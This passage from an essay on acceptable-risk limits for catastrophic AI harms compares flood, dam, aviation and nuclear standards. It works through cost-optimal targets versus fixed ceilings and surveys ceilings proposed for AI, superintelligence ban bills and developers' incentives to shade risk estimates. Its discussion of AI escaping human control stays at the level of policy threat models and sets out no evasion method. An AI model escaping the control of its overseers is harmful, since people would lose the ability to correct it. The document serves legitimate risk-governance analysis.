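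Dutch flood risk would fail both versions of the limit. The 1 in 100,000 chance of a flood killing at least 10,000 people is twice the proportional limit and 400 times the square limit. The National Academies note a similar gap in the United States, where coastal projects leave far more risk than modern dam rules allow, partly because people create the hazard of a dam but not that of a storm. They also cite a finding by Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, that the public accepts up to 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. Dams are a better comparison for AI than floods, because people make AI models and most of the people at risk from them have not chosen to be.

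### Fixed ceilings in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation limits each possible catastrophic failure to one in a billion flight hours, a figure derived from accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that limit equally among them.

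Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, based his limits for nuclear power on the risks of everyday life. He recommended an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 a year for each person's risk of death, which is about equal to the ordinary risks that people accept (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*) and close to an American's yearly risk of dying in a car accident. His design target was 1 in 100 million, about a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards. British regulators similarly based their two levels on industrial risks that society already accepted, and let operators exceed the lower level only in return for a benefit.

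These ceilings depend on the unit of exposure. A model that runs as 100,000 copies accumulates 876 million hours in a year. If the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours applied to each copy, it would allow about 0.9 catastrophes a year. If it applied to the model as a whole, the yearly probability would be about 1 in 114,000. Anyone who uses the aviation figure for AI has to choose between these two limits, which differ by a factor of 100,000.

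### Spending until the cost is grossly disproportionate

The National Academies object that an acceptable-risk standard singles out one level of risk, although any reduction has some value. British safety law deals with this by requiring operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 court ruling, operators have had to adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

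If g is the ratio at which the cost becomes grossly disproportionate, the duty changes the cost-optimal target to

P = k·r/(g·H)

When g is 10, the target is ten times stricter and spending rises by 2.3k. For the event that kills a million people, the target would be 1 in a million a year instead of 1 in 100,000, and the developer would spend $230 million more.

The main advantage for AI is that the developer, which knows what a safeguard costs, has to justify leaving it out. A regulator could ask, for example, why a developer does not monitor all of its internal agents, without first agreeing on the total risk. The weakness is that someone still has to estimate how much risk the safeguard removes. If a developer underestimates that by a factor of 1,000, a g of 10 corrects little of the error.

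### Four rules for one model

Suppose a model could help someone kill a million people, and the chance of this without further safeguards is 1 in 100 a year. If each death is valued at $10 million, H is $10 trillion. With k at $100 million and r at 1, the table compares the cost optimum with the two frequency limits and a flat ceiling of 1 in 100 million. The last column shows each rule's cost per extra life saved, compared with the row above or, for the first row, with no safeguards.

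| Rule | Accepted probability per year | Expected deaths per year | Spending on safeguards | Cost per extra life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost optimum | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $0.7 billion | $69,000 |
| Limit falls in proportion to deaths | 1 in 20 million | 0.05 | $1.2 billion | $53 million |
| Flat ceiling | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | $1.4 billion | $4 billion |
| Limit falls with the square of deaths | 1 in 400 billion | 0.0000025 | $2.2 billion | $83 billion |

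The accepted probabilities differ by a factor of four million, but the budgets differ by a factor of only about three, because each additional $100 million divides the risk by e. A developer with revenue of tens of billions of dollars could afford any of these budgets.

The budgets diverge if returns diminish faster. Suppose that halving P requires doubling the spending, and that the starting conditions still give an optimum of 1 in 100,000. Meeting the optimum then costs $100 million, the proportional limit $20 billion and the flat ceiling $100 billion. The square rule costs $400 trillion, more than the world produces in three years, so it would effectively ban the model.

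Nobody could verify compliance with any of the four rules. By the 3/n bound, verifying even the loosest would take 300,000 years of service without a catastrophe, and verifying the strictest would take 1.2 trillion. A safety case doesn't solve the problem, because its argument may be flawed. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is 1 in 10, as assumed earlier, the real risk is about 1 in 9,100 under the cost optimum and 1 in 10,000 under the other three. The choice of rule would then change the real risk by only about a tenth, which hardly justifies the extra $1.5 billion between the first row and the last.

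### Ceilings proposed for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants companies to prove that the annual risk of losing control of their systems is at most 1 in 100 million, a ceiling he describes as "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes him as saying that the companies admit to risks of 1 in 10, 1 in 5 or even 1 in 3 and cannot justify those numbers.

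Russell explains the figure differently in The New World. People accept a 1 in a million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown because the benefits are clear and engineers can quantify the safeguards. They might accept a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction from AI, which he compares to the risk from an asteroid. He concludes that the companies are off by a factor of 10 million, but he is comparing a yearly risk with estimates that may cover a longer period. If 1 in 10 is the risk over a decade, the yearly risk is about 1% and the factor is one million, so his point still holds.

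Russell's ceiling of 1 in 100 million is looser than a limit set in proportion to deaths. Extinction would kill 800,000 times as many people as a meltdown that killed 10,000, so if such a meltdown is allowed once in a million years, extinction would be allowed only once in 800 billion years. Even the earlier cost optimum for extinction, 1 in 800 million, is eight times stricter than his ceiling. His demand for proof is harder to meet, because no available method could show that a model stays under the ceiling.

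Russell also told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", as structural codes do. A single limit on the risk of loss of control would not do this, because the harm could range from an agent stealing computing power to extinction.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three of his students want companies to be required to calculate the risk that an advanced AI escapes human control. PC Gamer reports that they modeled the proposal on the work of Arthur Compton, who approved the first nuclear test in 1945 after putting the chance of igniting the atmosphere at slightly less than 1 in 3 million. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so that chance meant around 770 expected deaths. Requiring the calculation is easier than agreeing on a limit, and would at least make companies publish their assumptions.

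Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, object to letting developers or AI safety organisations set such limits. In their account, Starr held that technical experts in a democracy should quantify risks and let others decide which risks are acceptable. They want military AI to meet the thresholds that already apply to other safety-critical systems. They also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI systems fail in ways that people do not. Their argument is strongest for AI inside a weapon or a power station, where a threshold already exists. It gives less guidance on a general-purpose model that anyone might misuse. They also regard existential risk as speculative.

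Governments and companies have accepted in principle that risk should have a limit. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, according to Koessler and colleagues. The commitments let companies define those thresholds by capability instead of probability, and the frontier companies have chosen capability.

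### Refusing to build

JCSS accepts that for extreme consequences the right decision may be not to build, and some legislators have reached that conclusion about superintelligence. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for AI. Individuals who broke the ban could be imprisoned for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

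The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the new agency had staff and safety rules. The House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a level that many models on the market already exceed (The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Both versions were still in committee in November 2026. President Trump, by contrast, has said, "We will only encourage superintelligence" (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

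In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill on 8 September. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister to support it, but the government said it was not the right approach. An earlier public statement, with over 120,000 signatures by December 2025, asked for a ban only until superintelligence is controllable and has public support. Such a ban comes close to a ceiling with the burden of proof on the developer.

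Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk* that merely slowing AI development would do nothing to reduce the threat. This is too strong, because a delay lowers the risk if researchers use the time to find better safeguards. His argument holds if no safeguard could ever control a superintelligent system, because the whole risk would be irreducible. A planner would then have to compare that risk with the benefits, as in the models of whether to proceed with AI.

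A ban also has to work across borders. Miotti would combine an American ban with agreements and deterrence abroad, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Critics of the American bill warn that it could make the country less competitive. That concern is reasonable for the pause, which would stop a great deal of ordinary AI work in one country, but a ban on systems that nobody can control would sacrifice much less.

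### Are the limits arbitrary?

Different methods of setting a limit can give very different answers. Voortman's *Risk-based design of large-scale flood defence systems* (2003) applied four methods to the coast of Groningen, in the northern Netherlands. The three that included the cost of protection gave flood probabilities within a factor of 100 of each other. The fourth, a limit based on death statistics that ignored cost, could be up to 10 million times lower.

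Supporters of limits can reply that the cost optimum also depends on choices, such as the value of a life and the interest rate, and that people need a limit precisely when they cannot agree on those inputs. Both replies are fair, but neither supports any particular number. The Dutch choose the number openly. Parliament sets the standards in law, and the government evaluates them every twelve years.

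### Benefits that a limit gives up

Suppose the model in the table would save 12,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research, and meeting the flat ceiling instead of the cost optimum would delay its release by six months. The delay would lose 6,000 lives, while the stricter limit would save only about ten a year, so on those figures the ceiling is a mistake. If the real annual risk were still 1 in 100, or 10,000 expected deaths a year, and the delay removed most of it, waiting would be right. The strength of this objection to the ceiling therefore depends on the developer's evidence about the risk.

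Fairness is another reason to prefer a limit to a cost optimum, because the people who benefit from a model may not be those at risk. The Dutch limit protects the residents of a poor, deep polder even when the money would do more good elsewhere. Koessler and colleagues similarly note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. For AI, the argument is strongest for people who gain little from a model but would die in an attack, and weaker when almost everyone shares both the benefits and the risk.

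### Optimistic estimates

A ceiling can make a small change in a risk estimate very valuable to a developer. Suppose a developer estimates the risk of the same million-death event at 1 in 50 million, but the ceiling is 1 in 100 million. Halving one doubtful factor in the calculation would let it release a model worth $10 billion. Under a fee equal to the expected harm, the same change would save it only $100,000. Unjustified changes like this are also hard to detect, because estimates of this kind can be wrong by far more than a factor of two.

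A warning level would help, in addition to outside assessors and a prescribed method of calculation. Under the Dutch standards, each dike segment has a legal limit and a stricter alert value. When an inspection finds that the flood probability has passed the alert value, the responsible minister must be told, and the dike can qualify for subsidised reinforcement before it reaches the limit. An AI developer that had to report when its estimated risk reached a tenth of the ceiling would have to explain its estimate earlier, while less money depended on the answer.

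A ban avoids the estimate but gives developers a similar incentive to dispute the definition. According to its summary, the American bill covers systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The Standard describes the House version as covering AI that surpasses people in most fields. A model could meet one of these definitions but not the other, and its developer would choose the tests that supported its case. A limit on training operations is harder to dispute, but it is a much poorer guide to what the model can do.
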